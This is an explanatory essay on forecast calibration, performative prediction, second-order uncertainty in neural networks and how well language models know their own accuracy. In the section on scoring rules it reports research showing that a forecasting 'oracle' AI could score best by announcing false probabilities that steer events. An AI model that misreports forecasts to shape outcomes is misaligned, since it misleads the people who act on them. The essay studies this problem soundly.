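For a forecast p below 0.5, the gap between forecast and outcome is 1 − p, which is more than 0.5. For any other forecast it is p, which is at least 0.5. If we group forecasts into one row for each number announced, every row is therefore off by at least 0.5, and the expected calibration error is at least 0.5. Rain here behaves like the probabilistic liar. The adversary makes the rain depend on its own forecast, just as the diagonal lemma makes the liar sentence's truth depend on its own probability.

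Belot argues in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) that such sequences are the normal case. Suppose two players take turns extending a weather record, each adding as many days as they like. On every turn, the second player follows the adversary's rule until the average gap exceeds 0.25, either on the days with forecasts below 0.5 or on the rest. Whatever the first player does, the two average gaps never both settle at zero. Topologists call a set of sequences meagre, meaning negligibly small, if the second player can always keep the record out of it. The set of sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated is therefore meagre, yet a Bayesian forecaster must be certain that the weather will follow one of them.

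In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot calls this a kind of arrogance that Bayesian theory requires. A Bayesian cannot coherently adopt a set of credences as the best available and still think there is a chance they will fail, as a modest person might.

The argument's weak point is its standard for what is typical. In the same game, the second player could add a very long drought on one turn and a very long wet spell on the next, so that the overall frequency of rain swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. By Belot's standard, then, a typical sequence of coin tosses has no long-run frequency of heads. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues call the standard self-defeating in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, because meeting it requires extreme opinions about long-run frequencies before any evidence. Nielsen and Stewart (2019) reply in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*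 that Belot never endorsed the conditions behind this version of the argument and that a better version survives. They and Elga have also proposed more modest credences, but Gong and colleagues object in *Deceptive Credences* that these can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

The dispute is about how seriously a forecaster should take sequences of outcomes that nobody has a reason to produce. If people react to the forecast, they may produce such a sequence themselves, and it no longer matters what share of all possible sequences are of this kind.

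### Hiding the last digit

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster can stay approximately calibrated against the adversary by choosing each forecast partly at random. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to announce 0.49 or 0.51. The adversary may know about the coin but must choose the weather before the coin lands, so it can no longer make it rain on exactly the 0.49 days. If the adversary makes half of all days rainy, it will rain on about half the days in each group, and each forecast will differ from the observed frequency by about 0.01. If it makes rain more common, the frequency will rise in both groups, and the forecaster can raise both forecasts.

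The general proof, which Foster and Vohra outline in *Calibration* (2011), starts with an adversary that must announce its plan first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could then work out each day's chance of rain and announce it to the nearest tenth, say, and would be calibrated apart from rounding. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, in a finite game where one side's loss is the other's gain, a player who can randomise loses nothing by committing first. Some randomised forecasting plan must therefore do just as well against every adversary.

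In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) let the adversary know every past forecast and outcome, and even the exact probabilities with which the forecaster will pick today's number. But the adversary must fix the weather before it sees the number itself. Otherwise randomising is useless, because the adversary can apply the old rule to whatever the forecaster announces. Very little has to stay hidden, though. In *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, Foster randomises only between two neighbouring forecasts, so the adversary is unsure of at most the last digit.

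A forecaster can also be calibrated without randomizing if the test is slightly more lenient. Gupta and Ramdas let it announce a narrow interval, such as 0.49 to 0.51, and judge it by the end nearer to the outcome. It can then be calibrated to within a small tolerance, and its error beyond that tolerance falls in proportion to 1/T after T forecasts instead of 1/√T.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) surveys another such method, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005. In a simple version, the forecaster adds up its past errors for each number it could announce, giving most weight to errors from similar forecasts. It then announces a number for which this total is zero. If the total is positive everywhere, its forecasts have been too low, so it announces 1, and if the total is negative everywhere, it announces 0. The weights vary smoothly, so the total cannot change sign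 without passing through zero. Against the adversary, this forecaster ends up very close to 0.5 on almost all days, sometimes just below and sometimes just above. An inspector who groups 0.499 with 0.501 will find the forecasts well calibrated, but one who separates them will find them badly wrong.

These guarantees make a good calibration record less impressive, because none of the methods uses any knowledge of the weather. Foster and Vohra describe an extension in which the forecasts match the frequencies on every set of days that a computer program could pick out in advance. They also report a theorem of Alvaro Sandroni about any test that reaches a verdict after finitely many days and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would very probably pass. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass such a test with the same probability by randomising suitably. So a doctor who checks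 her program's past percentages learns how to interpret them, but not whether they rest on any knowledge of pneumonia.

### When the audience sees the number

Foster and Vohra's forecaster has to hide its forecast until the outcome is set, which a public forecaster can't do. Depositors, voters and drivers react to the forecast they hear. The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that such reactions made accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answered him with a fixed-point argument.

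Let f(p) be the chance of the event once the forecaster has announced p. A forecast is correct if it is still right after people have reacted to it:

p = f(p)

If f is continuous, such a forecast always exists. The difference f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so it must be zero for some p from 0 to 1. Oakes's function and the adversary's have no such forecast only because they are discontinuous. Real audiences usually respond more gradually, since some people will react to a forecast of 45% and others only to one of 60%.

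There may be several correct forecasts. Suppose a bank has three large depositors and will fail if at least two withdraw their money. Each of them independently withdraws with a probability equal to the published forecast of failure. The chance of failure is then

f(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

which equals p at 0, 1/2 and 1. If the forecaster announces that the bank is safe, nobody withdraws and it survives. If the forecaster announces certain failure, everybody withdraws and it fails. Both forecasts are self-fulfilling, and so is 1/2.

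Calibration gives no basis for choosing between them. The Brier score does, but it doesn't favor the outcome that is better for depositors. The expected loss from announcing p is 4p²(1 − p)², which is zero at both 0 and 1, so the forecaster scores equally well by saving the bank or ruining it. The loss is highest at 1/2, where it is 0.25. A forecaster who gave every such bank a 50% chance of failure would be perfectly calibrated but would score worse than one who announced any other number.

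Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves both halves of this in general. A forecaster who does not know f can learn a calibrated rule from n observed reactions, with an error of roughly 1/√n, even if f jumps. "Calibrated" here means passing every check on a list chosen beforehand. If the audience brings about the event exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, no rule can pass both a check on forecasts below 0.5 and a check on all the others. But a rule that picks 0.499 or 0.501 with equal probability passes any check that treats the two numbers almost alike. A logical inductor's calibration also depends on using continuous checks of this kind. The paper also proves that forecasts that pass every continuous check may explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the worst possible score, as the forecast of 1/2 does for the bank.

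Machine-learning researchers have called this subject performative prediction since a 2020 paper by Perdomo and others. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the field aims to find models that work well on the data their own use produces. How often f is steep enough to matter has to be measured. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a prediction market's price changes an election only if it stays common knowledge long enough to organise what people do, and donors and journalists respond to polls and debates at the same time. A high price can also help or hurt a candidate, because supporters may stay at home if the win looks certain.

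### A score that rewards a wrong forecast

Suppose that drivers fill their tanks when they hear that petrol may run short, so that

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

Suppose a shortage has a 20% chance of happening if a forecaster rules it out and a 70% chance if the forecaster announces it as certain. If f(p), the chance of a shortage after a forecast of p, rises linearly between these values, the only correct forecast is 0.4. The expected Brier loss is the sum of the unavoidable loss, f(p)(1 − f(p)), and the penalty for stating the wrong number, (p − f(p))².

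| Forecast announced | Chance of a shortage | Unavoidable loss | Penalty for inaccuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The forecaster does best by announcing a 0% chance of a shortage, although it knows that the chance will then be 20%. When a forecast has no effect on the event, the unavoidable part of the loss is fixed. Here, a false announcement reduces that part by making the event easier to predict, and the reduction is larger than the penalty for inaccuracy.

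In this case the false forecast happens to help drivers. If the chance of a shortage were 0.3 + 0.5p, the correct forecast would be 0.6, again with a loss of 0.24. The forecaster could then reduce its loss to 0.20 by announcing that a shortage was certain, which would raise the real chance from 0.6 to 0.8.

Other strictly proper scores, which reward honesty when forecasts don't affect the outcome, share the Brier score's problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for every such score, some audience makes a wrong forecast optimal, even when that audience damps the forecast's influence and there is only one correct answer. If the audience's reaction is a random draw from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct, except possibly at the extremes of 0 and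 1. Oesterheld and colleagues are interested in "oracle" AI, a proposed kind of system that would make forecasts without pursuing goals of its own, and such a score would give it a reason to steer events.

The forecaster's influence limits the error, so a forecaster whom few people listen to has little to gain from lying. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast p differs from the true chance by at most the steepest slope of f times the distance of p from 1/2. For the petrol forecast, this limit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the actual error is 0.20.

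### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to change the score. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct proper scores that bring the best forecast as close to a correct one as desired, provided there is a known limit on how steep f is. However, the stakes must vary enormously across the scale. In their example, an expert is paid millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can achieve this, and some error in proportion to the forecaster's influence always remains. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, avoids the problem in a different model by adding audits, which allow the use of a simple class of scores that discourage manipulation.

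Another remedy keeps the same score but changes how the forecaster learns. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training it to match the outcomes that followed its last forecast, as though the new forecast could not affect them. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p and a first forecast of 0, it moves to 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, and approaches 0.4. It has no incentive to make the event more predictable, because it gets no credit for doing so. With the three depositors, however, the result depends on the starting point. A first forecast of 0.4 leads to 0.35, then 0.28, and eventually to a safe bank, while a first forecast of 0.6 leads to 0.65, then 0.72, and eventually to a failed one. Nobody has chosen the outcome, which Oesterheld and colleagues count as an advantage over a forecaster that chooses it to improve its score, but the bank can still fail.

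*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) instead has the forecaster state the probability of the event given each way people might react. Suppose petrol runs short with probability 0.7 if drivers rush to the pumps and 0.2 if they don't, and that they rush with a probability equal to the published forecast. This gives the same f as before. But 0.7 and 0.2 are the correct conditional forecasts whatever the published forecast is, because it affects the shortage only by changing what drivers do.

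Conditional forecasts are also more useful when a forecast is meant to prevent what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in time to avert it. If a hospital treats every patient with a high predicted risk, the predictions may look miscalibrated because the treatment works. A doctor would rather know the risk both with and without treatment.

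The forecaster may still have a reason to lie. If only the forecast for the reaction that occurs is scored, an honest forecaster expects a Brier loss of 0.21 when drivers rush and 0.16 when they stay calm. If stating 0.3 instead of 0.7 for the case where they rush would keep them at home, the forecaster lowers its expected loss by lying, and the false forecast is never tested. Similarly, the agent in the previous section kept its false belief because it never took the right-hand path. Economists have proposed that when a single decision maker controls the reaction, she sometimes choose at random, so that every conditional forecast has some chance of being tested. A hospital could do this in a clinical trial, but nobody can randomize how a country's drivers react.

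## Can a network learn second-order probabilities from data?

A doctor who knows her program's record can tell how often its 50% forecasts come true, but not why it gave 50%. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neural network that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone will need a cast. The network might give a scan 50% because the scan is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty), or because it can't distinguish scans that clearly call for a cast from scans that clearly don't (epistemic uncertainty). A standard classifier outputs one probability for each possible answer, so its output is 50% in both cases.

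### One label per input

A classifier learns from examples that pair an input with a label, such as a scan and whether the patient needed a cast. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, such as the Brier score, over these examples. If the network can't distinguish the scans in some group, it gives them all the same probability. Its loss on the group is lowest when that probability equals the share of those patients who needed a cast.

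Suppose one bag holds fair coins, and another holds two-headed and two-tailed coins in equal numbers. The network sees each coin tossed once and can't tell the coins within a bag apart. Half the tosses from each bag land heads, so it learns to predict heads with probability 0.5 for both. With only one toss per coin, the data determine only the average chance of heads in each bag, no matter how many coins are tossed.

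The size of the loss doesn't distinguish the two bags either, because a forecast of 0.5 has a Brier loss of 0.25 on every toss from both. In the terms of *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), this loss is entirely irreducible for the fair coins and entirely due to the learner's imperfect knowledge for the others, but training measures only the total.

The coin of unknown bias in an earlier section was an easier case because the learner could toss it repeatedly. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that a network usually gets at most one label for each input, so it has to assume that similar inputs have similar chances of each label. The labels for a group of scans work like repeated tosses of one coin if this assumption holds for them, but one label per scan may not show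 when it's wrong.

### Trying to reward honest uncertainty

In evidential deep learning, researchers train a single network to output a distribution over possible probabilities instead of one probability. For a yes-or-no question, the network can output two positive numbers that act like counts of evidence for each answer. Two large, equal numbers put almost all the weight on probabilities near 0.5, while a pair of ones spreads the weight evenly from 0 to 1. The network is meant to concentrate its distribution only where it has learned enough. But it still trains on single labels, so the method works only if the loss rewards distributions that reflect how much the network has learned.

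One common loss is the average of an ordinary loss over the network's distribution. Let θ be a possible chance of heads, m and v the mean and variance of the distribution, and y the outcome, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. For the Brier score, the average is

E[(θ − y)²] = (m − y)² + v

Any spread in the distribution adds to the loss, so the network minimizes its loss by reporting a single chance with complete certainty, whether it has seen three tosses or three thousand. Bengs and colleagues prove that the same problem affects other common losses.

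Designers of evidential methods usually add a penalty for departing from an even spread, multiplied by a weight λ. Suppose a share s of the tosses in the data landed heads. If the penalty applies to each example and the ordinary loss is logarithmic, the two evidence numbers with the lowest total loss are

1 + s/λ and 1 + (1 − s)/λ

A Bayesian who started by treating every bias as equally likely would have the same distribution after 1/λ tosses. With λ = 0.1, the network's output is therefore as uncertain as that of a Bayesian who has seen ten tosses, even if the network has seen ten thousand. Bengs and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 10 in a simulation with the Brier score and 100 tosses of a fair coin. The entropy of the best distribution rose from 0 to 9.7 bits, close to the maximum of about 10, so the designer's choice of λ largely determined how uncertain the network appeared to be.

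Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, ask whether any other loss could work. The Brier score rewards a forecaster for stating her real credence, so they look for a loss that would similarly reward a learner for reporting its real distribution over chances. If m is the mean of that real distribution, the expected loss from reporting any distribution R is

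m × L(R, heads) + (1 − m) × L(R, tails)

This formula uses only the mean of the learner's belief. A learner certain that a coin is fair and a learner certain that it has two identical faces both have m = 0.5, so every report has the same expected loss for both of them. No loss can therefore make reporting its true belief the uniquely best choice for each learner. The paper's theorems cover two broad classes of loss, which Bengs and colleagues concede are not exhaustive, but this argument applies to any loss that compares a reported distribution with a single outcome.

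Evidential methods may still be useful. According to *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), many researchers consider them the state of the art for detecting unfamiliar inputs, resisting inputs designed to fool a network, and choosing which examples to label next. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, conclude that the methods can perform well on such tasks despite measuring uncertainty poorly, and suggest adding uncertainty about the network itself, which takes more computation. A score can help with these tasks if it is usually higher for the right inputs, even if its value doesn't correspond to any real uncertainty. But the doctor needs more than a ranking if she wants to know how far from 50% the true chance might be.

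### Training on pairs of labels

Tossing each coin twice solves the problem of the two bags. The probability of two heads is the average of θ², and subtracting the square of the average chance gives the variance:

- fair coins: 0.25 − 0.25 = 0
- coins with two identical faces: 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25

For the X-rays, the second toss could be a second doctor's independent opinion of the same scan. If the scans are ambiguous, the two doctors will disagree on about half of them. If the scans are clear but the network can't tell them apart, the doctors will always agree.

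Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. Their network learns to predict two independent answers to each question, and it sees the first answer before predicting the second. They compare it to a student who looks at someone else's paper, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer. Write p(y) for the network's probability of answer y, and p(y | y) for its probability of y as the second answer when the first was also y. Its estimate of the variance is

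p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)]

For the fair coins this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, and for the others it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The trained network doesn't need a second answer from an expert, because it can use its own guess as the first answer and compute how much its prediction changes.

Johnson and colleagues prove that a network is calibrated on pairs exactly when its single-answer probabilities are calibrated and its variances are correct on average. The variance also limits how often the network's probability can be far from the true chance. For example, among inputs with an estimated variance of at most 0.0005, at least 95% have a true chance within 0.1 of the network's probability.

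They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small pictures of ten kinds of object, each labelled by more than 50 people. The networks had to predict what share of people would choose each label. They used half the pictures for training and validation and the rest for testing. They also trained new networks on a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels in the middle of each picture. If the method is accurate, its estimated variance should match its actual squared error.

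| Method | Estimated variance | Actual squared error | Estimated, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separately trained networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, network designed for better calibration | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

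The eight separately trained networks had almost three times as much error on the harder task, but they disagreed with one another no more than on the easier one. The better of the two pair-prediction networks estimated its own error almost exactly on both tasks, and on the original pictures it was as accurate as the group of eight.

Pair prediction also works for text, where a reply may have a low probability only because the answer can be phrased in many ways. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π, with early digits appearing more often. The model had not learned the 2,506th digit. When asked about it, the model gave a probability of about 0.2% to a reply that spelled out "seven". That probability rose to 2.4% after the model was shown the same reply as a supposed expert's answer. The ratio of the first probability to the second,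 0.09, measures the model's confidence after allowing for the variety of phrasings. If the model is calibrated on pairs, the average rate of false replies is at most 1 minus the average of this ratio.

In the experiment, the false replies mostly stayed within this limit, and filtering by confidence removed them more effectively than the other methods tested. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and for a few garbled replies it reached about 10,000. The guarantee depends on calibration over all possible pairs of texts, which is hard to achieve.

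### More than two labels

Pairs reveal the variance of the chances but not their whole distribution. Suppose half the coins in a third bag land heads with probability 0.25 and half with probability 0.75. In a fourth bag, one coin in eight is two-headed, one in eight is two-tailed, and the rest are fair. In both bags, the chance of heads has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0625. Two tosses of a coin give two heads with probability 0.3125 in either bag, and three tosses give three heads with probability 0.21875. The bags first differ at four tosses, where the probability of four heads is about 0.160 for the third bag and 0.172 for the fourth.

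In general, the probability of k heads in k tosses is the average of θᵏ, so k labels per input determine the first k of these averages, called moments. The number of moments needed depends on the measure of uncertainty. Two labels per input are enough to determine the average of θ(1 − θ), the irreducible Brier loss, which is 0.1875 for both the third and fourth bags. The average entropy is 0.81 bits for the third bag and 0.75 for the fourth, so two labels can't determine it.

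Ahdritz and colleagues call a network higher-order calibrated if the distribution of label probabilities it predicts for an input matches the real distribution among all inputs that get the same prediction. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is then correct on average over those inputs. Their method can start from an ordinary classifier, grouping inputs by its predictions. They then collect k labels for each input in a separate sample, and use the distribution of label frequencies across the inputs in each group as the prediction for that group. As k grows, the result approaches higher-order calibration, without any assumption about how the label probabilities vary between inputs.

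Researchers trained a classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and used half of CIFAR-10H to add distributions of human labels. With one label per picture, the average error in the classifier's estimate of aleatoric entropy was 0.501. It fell to 0.307 with two labels, 0.158 with five, 0.088 with ten and 0.026 with fifty, while accuracy stayed at about 91%. A group of eight ordinary networks trained on single labels had an error of 0.308, about the same as the classifier with two labels per picture, and a large improvement over the group came only with five or more.

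Bengs and colleagues argued that a second-order distribution has no ground truth, because each input has only one true chance. They concluded that a learner of such distributions must be Bayesian and start from a prior. Ahdritz and colleagues avoid this conclusion by using the distribution to describe how often different chances occur in a group of inputs. Researchers can estimate these frequencies from data. However, the distribution then applies to a particular input only as a member of its group, just as ordinary calibration does.

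Repeated labels are also not always available. Crowd workers can label one picture many times, and researchers training a network to imitate a larger one can sample the larger network's answer to the same input repeatedly. But a patient's illness happens only once. Asking more doctors about a scan measures how often they disagree, not the chance that the patient will recover. An earlier method, *Second Order Calibration* (2015), used a known formula for how outcomes vary around the underlying chance, which researchers often don't have either.

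### What ensembles and Bayesian methods assume

Most attempts to measure epistemic uncertainty use one label per example and rely on assumptions to supply the information those labels lack. A Bayesian neural network, for example, starts with a prior over its parameter settings and updates it on the training data. If the settings that remain plausible give different predictions for a scan, the network has high epistemic uncertainty about that scan. Exact updating is infeasible for large networks, so researchers use approximations.

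An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks, like the eight in the experiments above, whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. Dropout sampling needs only one network. It switches off a random set of units for each prediction and measures how much the predictions vary, so the result depends partly on how many units the designer chooses to switch off.

Like the Bayesian agents in an earlier section, such a network is sure to learn the truth only if the truth is among its hypotheses and its updating is accurate enough. Ahdritz and colleagues note that researchers often can't check whether the truth is among the hypotheses or carry out the updating. In a simple simulation by Johnson and colleagues, the true chance changed too rapidly with the input for the models to follow. An ensemble and an approximate Bayesian method both became confident in wrong probabilities, even with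 a lot of data. Members of an ensemble can agree because they share a limitation.

The assumptions matter even more when the data change. Suppose a network learned from pairs of labels that scans with a 50% forecast are usually ambiguous, and a hospital then installs a new X-ray machine. If the network can't read the new images and gives them all 50%, it may still report almost no epistemic uncertainty, because its guarantee covers only scans like those it was trained on. A Bayesian method or an ensemble might give very different predictions for unfamiliar images and so reveal the problem. Whether it does depends on the prior or on how the ensemble's networks happen to differ, and the old labels can't show whether it will. Johnson and colleagues did not test this kind of change with the scrambled pictures, because they trained new networks on them.

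### Do a language model's predictions average out?

Language models can learn from examples in their prompts without any change to their parameters. Several researchers have proposed that this in-context learning is approximately Bayesian inference. If so, a model's continuations could reveal its second-order uncertainty. Suppose a model gives a coin a 0.5 probability of landing heads on the next toss. If it treats the coin as fair, it should generate two heads in a row a quarter of the time. If it treats the coin as having two identical faces, but doesn't know whether they are heads or tails, it should do so half the time. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) point out in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that repeated continuations can distinguish such cases even when the next-toss probability is the same.

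This works only if the model's predictions have the martingale property, which means that generating more data does not change them on average. For the coin of unknown bias, a Bayesian who has seen one head gives the next head 2/3. If she imagines a second head, her probability for the toss after it rises to 3/4, and if she imagines a tail, it falls to 1/2. The average is still

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

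This is the expectation form of van Fraassen's Reflection, applied to data the reasoner made up. Imagined tosses carry no information about the real coin, so they should not change her credence on average. Falck and colleagues call it an "introspective hallucination" when a language model violates this condition.

Researchers gave six language models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, a record of 50 tosses of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. They then generated many continuations and checked whether the averages fell within the range expected of a Bayesian learner. Most models passed with continuations of 25 tosses, GPT-4 being the main exception, but there were more failures with 100 tosses. In one test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested clearly failed except GPT-3.5, which deviated in other settings. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test with written records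 of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

Another test checked whether a model's epistemic uncertainty shrank as it saw more tosses. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few tosses. GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have done worse than GPT-3 on the coin tests because they were trained to follow instructions.

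Failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than failures on short ones. If a model departs from Bayesian prediction on 1% of steps, it will do so at least once in 22% of continuations of 25 tosses and in 63% of continuations of 100. Falck and colleagues put more weight on the short continuations for this reason. Passing does not show that a model has learned anything from the record. A model that always gave heads a probability of 0.5 would pass, because its predictions would never change.

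Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but measure how much worse they make the predictions, in bits of extra log loss. A language model's prediction for the next toss often depends on the order of the earlier ones, which a Bayesian's would not. After 256 examples of yes-or-no data, with a small adjustment to rule out probabilities of zero, the log loss of two Qwen2.5 models was only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction higher than a Bayesian's. With few examples, the models were also clearly closer to the Bayesian than to a simple rule that predicts from the frequencies so far.

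This defends the models' next-step predictions well, but not the use of their continuations to measure epistemic uncertainty. The smaller Qwen model's probabilities were about four percentage points from the Bayesian's on average. After 256 tosses, the Bayesian's uncertainty about the coin's bias has a standard deviation of at most about three points. An error of four points hardly affects a prediction of the next toss, but it is larger than the uncertainty the continuations are supposed to measure.

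*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) shows that some network designs ignore the order of their examples but still lack the martingale property. For example, a model might give heads a probability of 0.5 before any toss and 0.6 after one toss, whatever the result. Order can't matter with only one toss, but the prediction should stay at 0.5 on average, and it rises instead. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) encourages a model to generate data that doesn't depend on order, and filters out generations that a Bayesian would not produce. The resulting estimate of uncertainty describes the model together with the filter, and the model might behave differently without it.

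## Do language models know how likely they are to be right?

Researchers need a Bayesian calculation to judge a language model's predictions about coin tosses. Factual questions are easier to mark because researchers can look up the answers. They can ask a model thousands of these questions, record its confidence in each answer, and measure its calibration. But they first have to decide what counts as the model's confidence.

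### Output probabilities, agreement and stated percentages

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model assigns 0.6 to "Thomas" and then 0.9 to "Jefferson", the answer "Thomas Jefferson" has a probability of 0.54.

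This number takes almost no computation, but it can be low only because an answer can be phrased in many ways (see the previous section). Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where each answer is a single token.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering have the opposite problem. The reasoning usually settles on an answer before the model writes it on the final line, so the final tokens get probabilities close to 1 even if the reasoning was wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found a calibration error of 0.36 when they used these probabilities as confidence scores for a model that was right 63% of the time. The probabilities still ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any method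 in that test. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Another approach is to ask the same question repeatedly and use the share of samples that agree as the model's confidence. The samples can differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Paraphrases are a problem here too. Suppose that of ten samples, three read "Jefferson", three "Thomas Jefferson", two "It was Thomas Jefferson" and two "John Adams". Treated as four different answers, they have an entropy of 1.97 bits, close to the maximum of 2. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, first groups the samples that mean the same thing. That gives eight samples for Jefferson and two for Adams, and an entropy of 0.72 bits.

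Checking whether a model's sampled answers agree takes many times more computation than generating a single answer, and it can't detect a mistake the model makes every time. It also fails on questions with many right answers. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of naming a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time, but its samples would rarely agree.

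Verbalised confidence is the percentage a model gives when someone asks how confident it is. It applies to the claim regardless of how it is worded, and users can get it even when the developer keeps the token probabilities private. However, the model generates the percentage the same way it generates any other text. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) shows that these percentages cluster on a few values, which models give for both right and wrong answers. Lindsey notes that models sometimes claim knowledge they lack or deny knowledge they have. The next section covers whether such reports come from the model's internal state at all.

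### What the first studies found

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities were well calibrated, even on a test designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration clearly worse, because the models chose that option too rarely.

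For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer, then showed it that answer and asked whether it was true or false. They called the probability the model assigned to "true" P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, it became reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the rest. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, though less for code and maths problems than for short answers.

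The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing any answer, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each question, and if 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". A model can attempt the same question many times, whereas most forecasters of illness get one outcome per patient, which the previous section showed is too little to separate chance from ignorance.

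| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score | AUROC, trained on all four | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

For the model trained only on trivia, ranking carried over to new tasks better than calibration did. It ranked arithmetic questions very well by how likely it was to answer them correctly. But on story completion it gave low probabilities to almost everything, and its Brier score of 0.43 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

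A model could also predict whether it will be right by learning which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this by comparing two models with similar ability but different training data. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

In the same year, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions, using its measured accuracy as the target. This showed that a model can learn to put calibrated probabilities into words, but GPT-3 needed training on a record of its own results to do so.

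Most people use models that were trained further after learning to predict text, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. This can damage calibration. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same in models trained on human feedback, but a simple correction largely restored calibration on three tests. They raised each probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescaled the results to sum to 1, which turns 95% on a two-way question into about 76% and keeps the options in the same order. This suggests that the training had mostly exaggerated the models' preferences rather than erased what distinguished a good answer from a bad one, although the researchers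 warned that more intensive training might do damage that this kind of correction couldn't repair.

In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues found that, for models trained on human feedback, verbalised confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities.

### Calibrated models that still make things up

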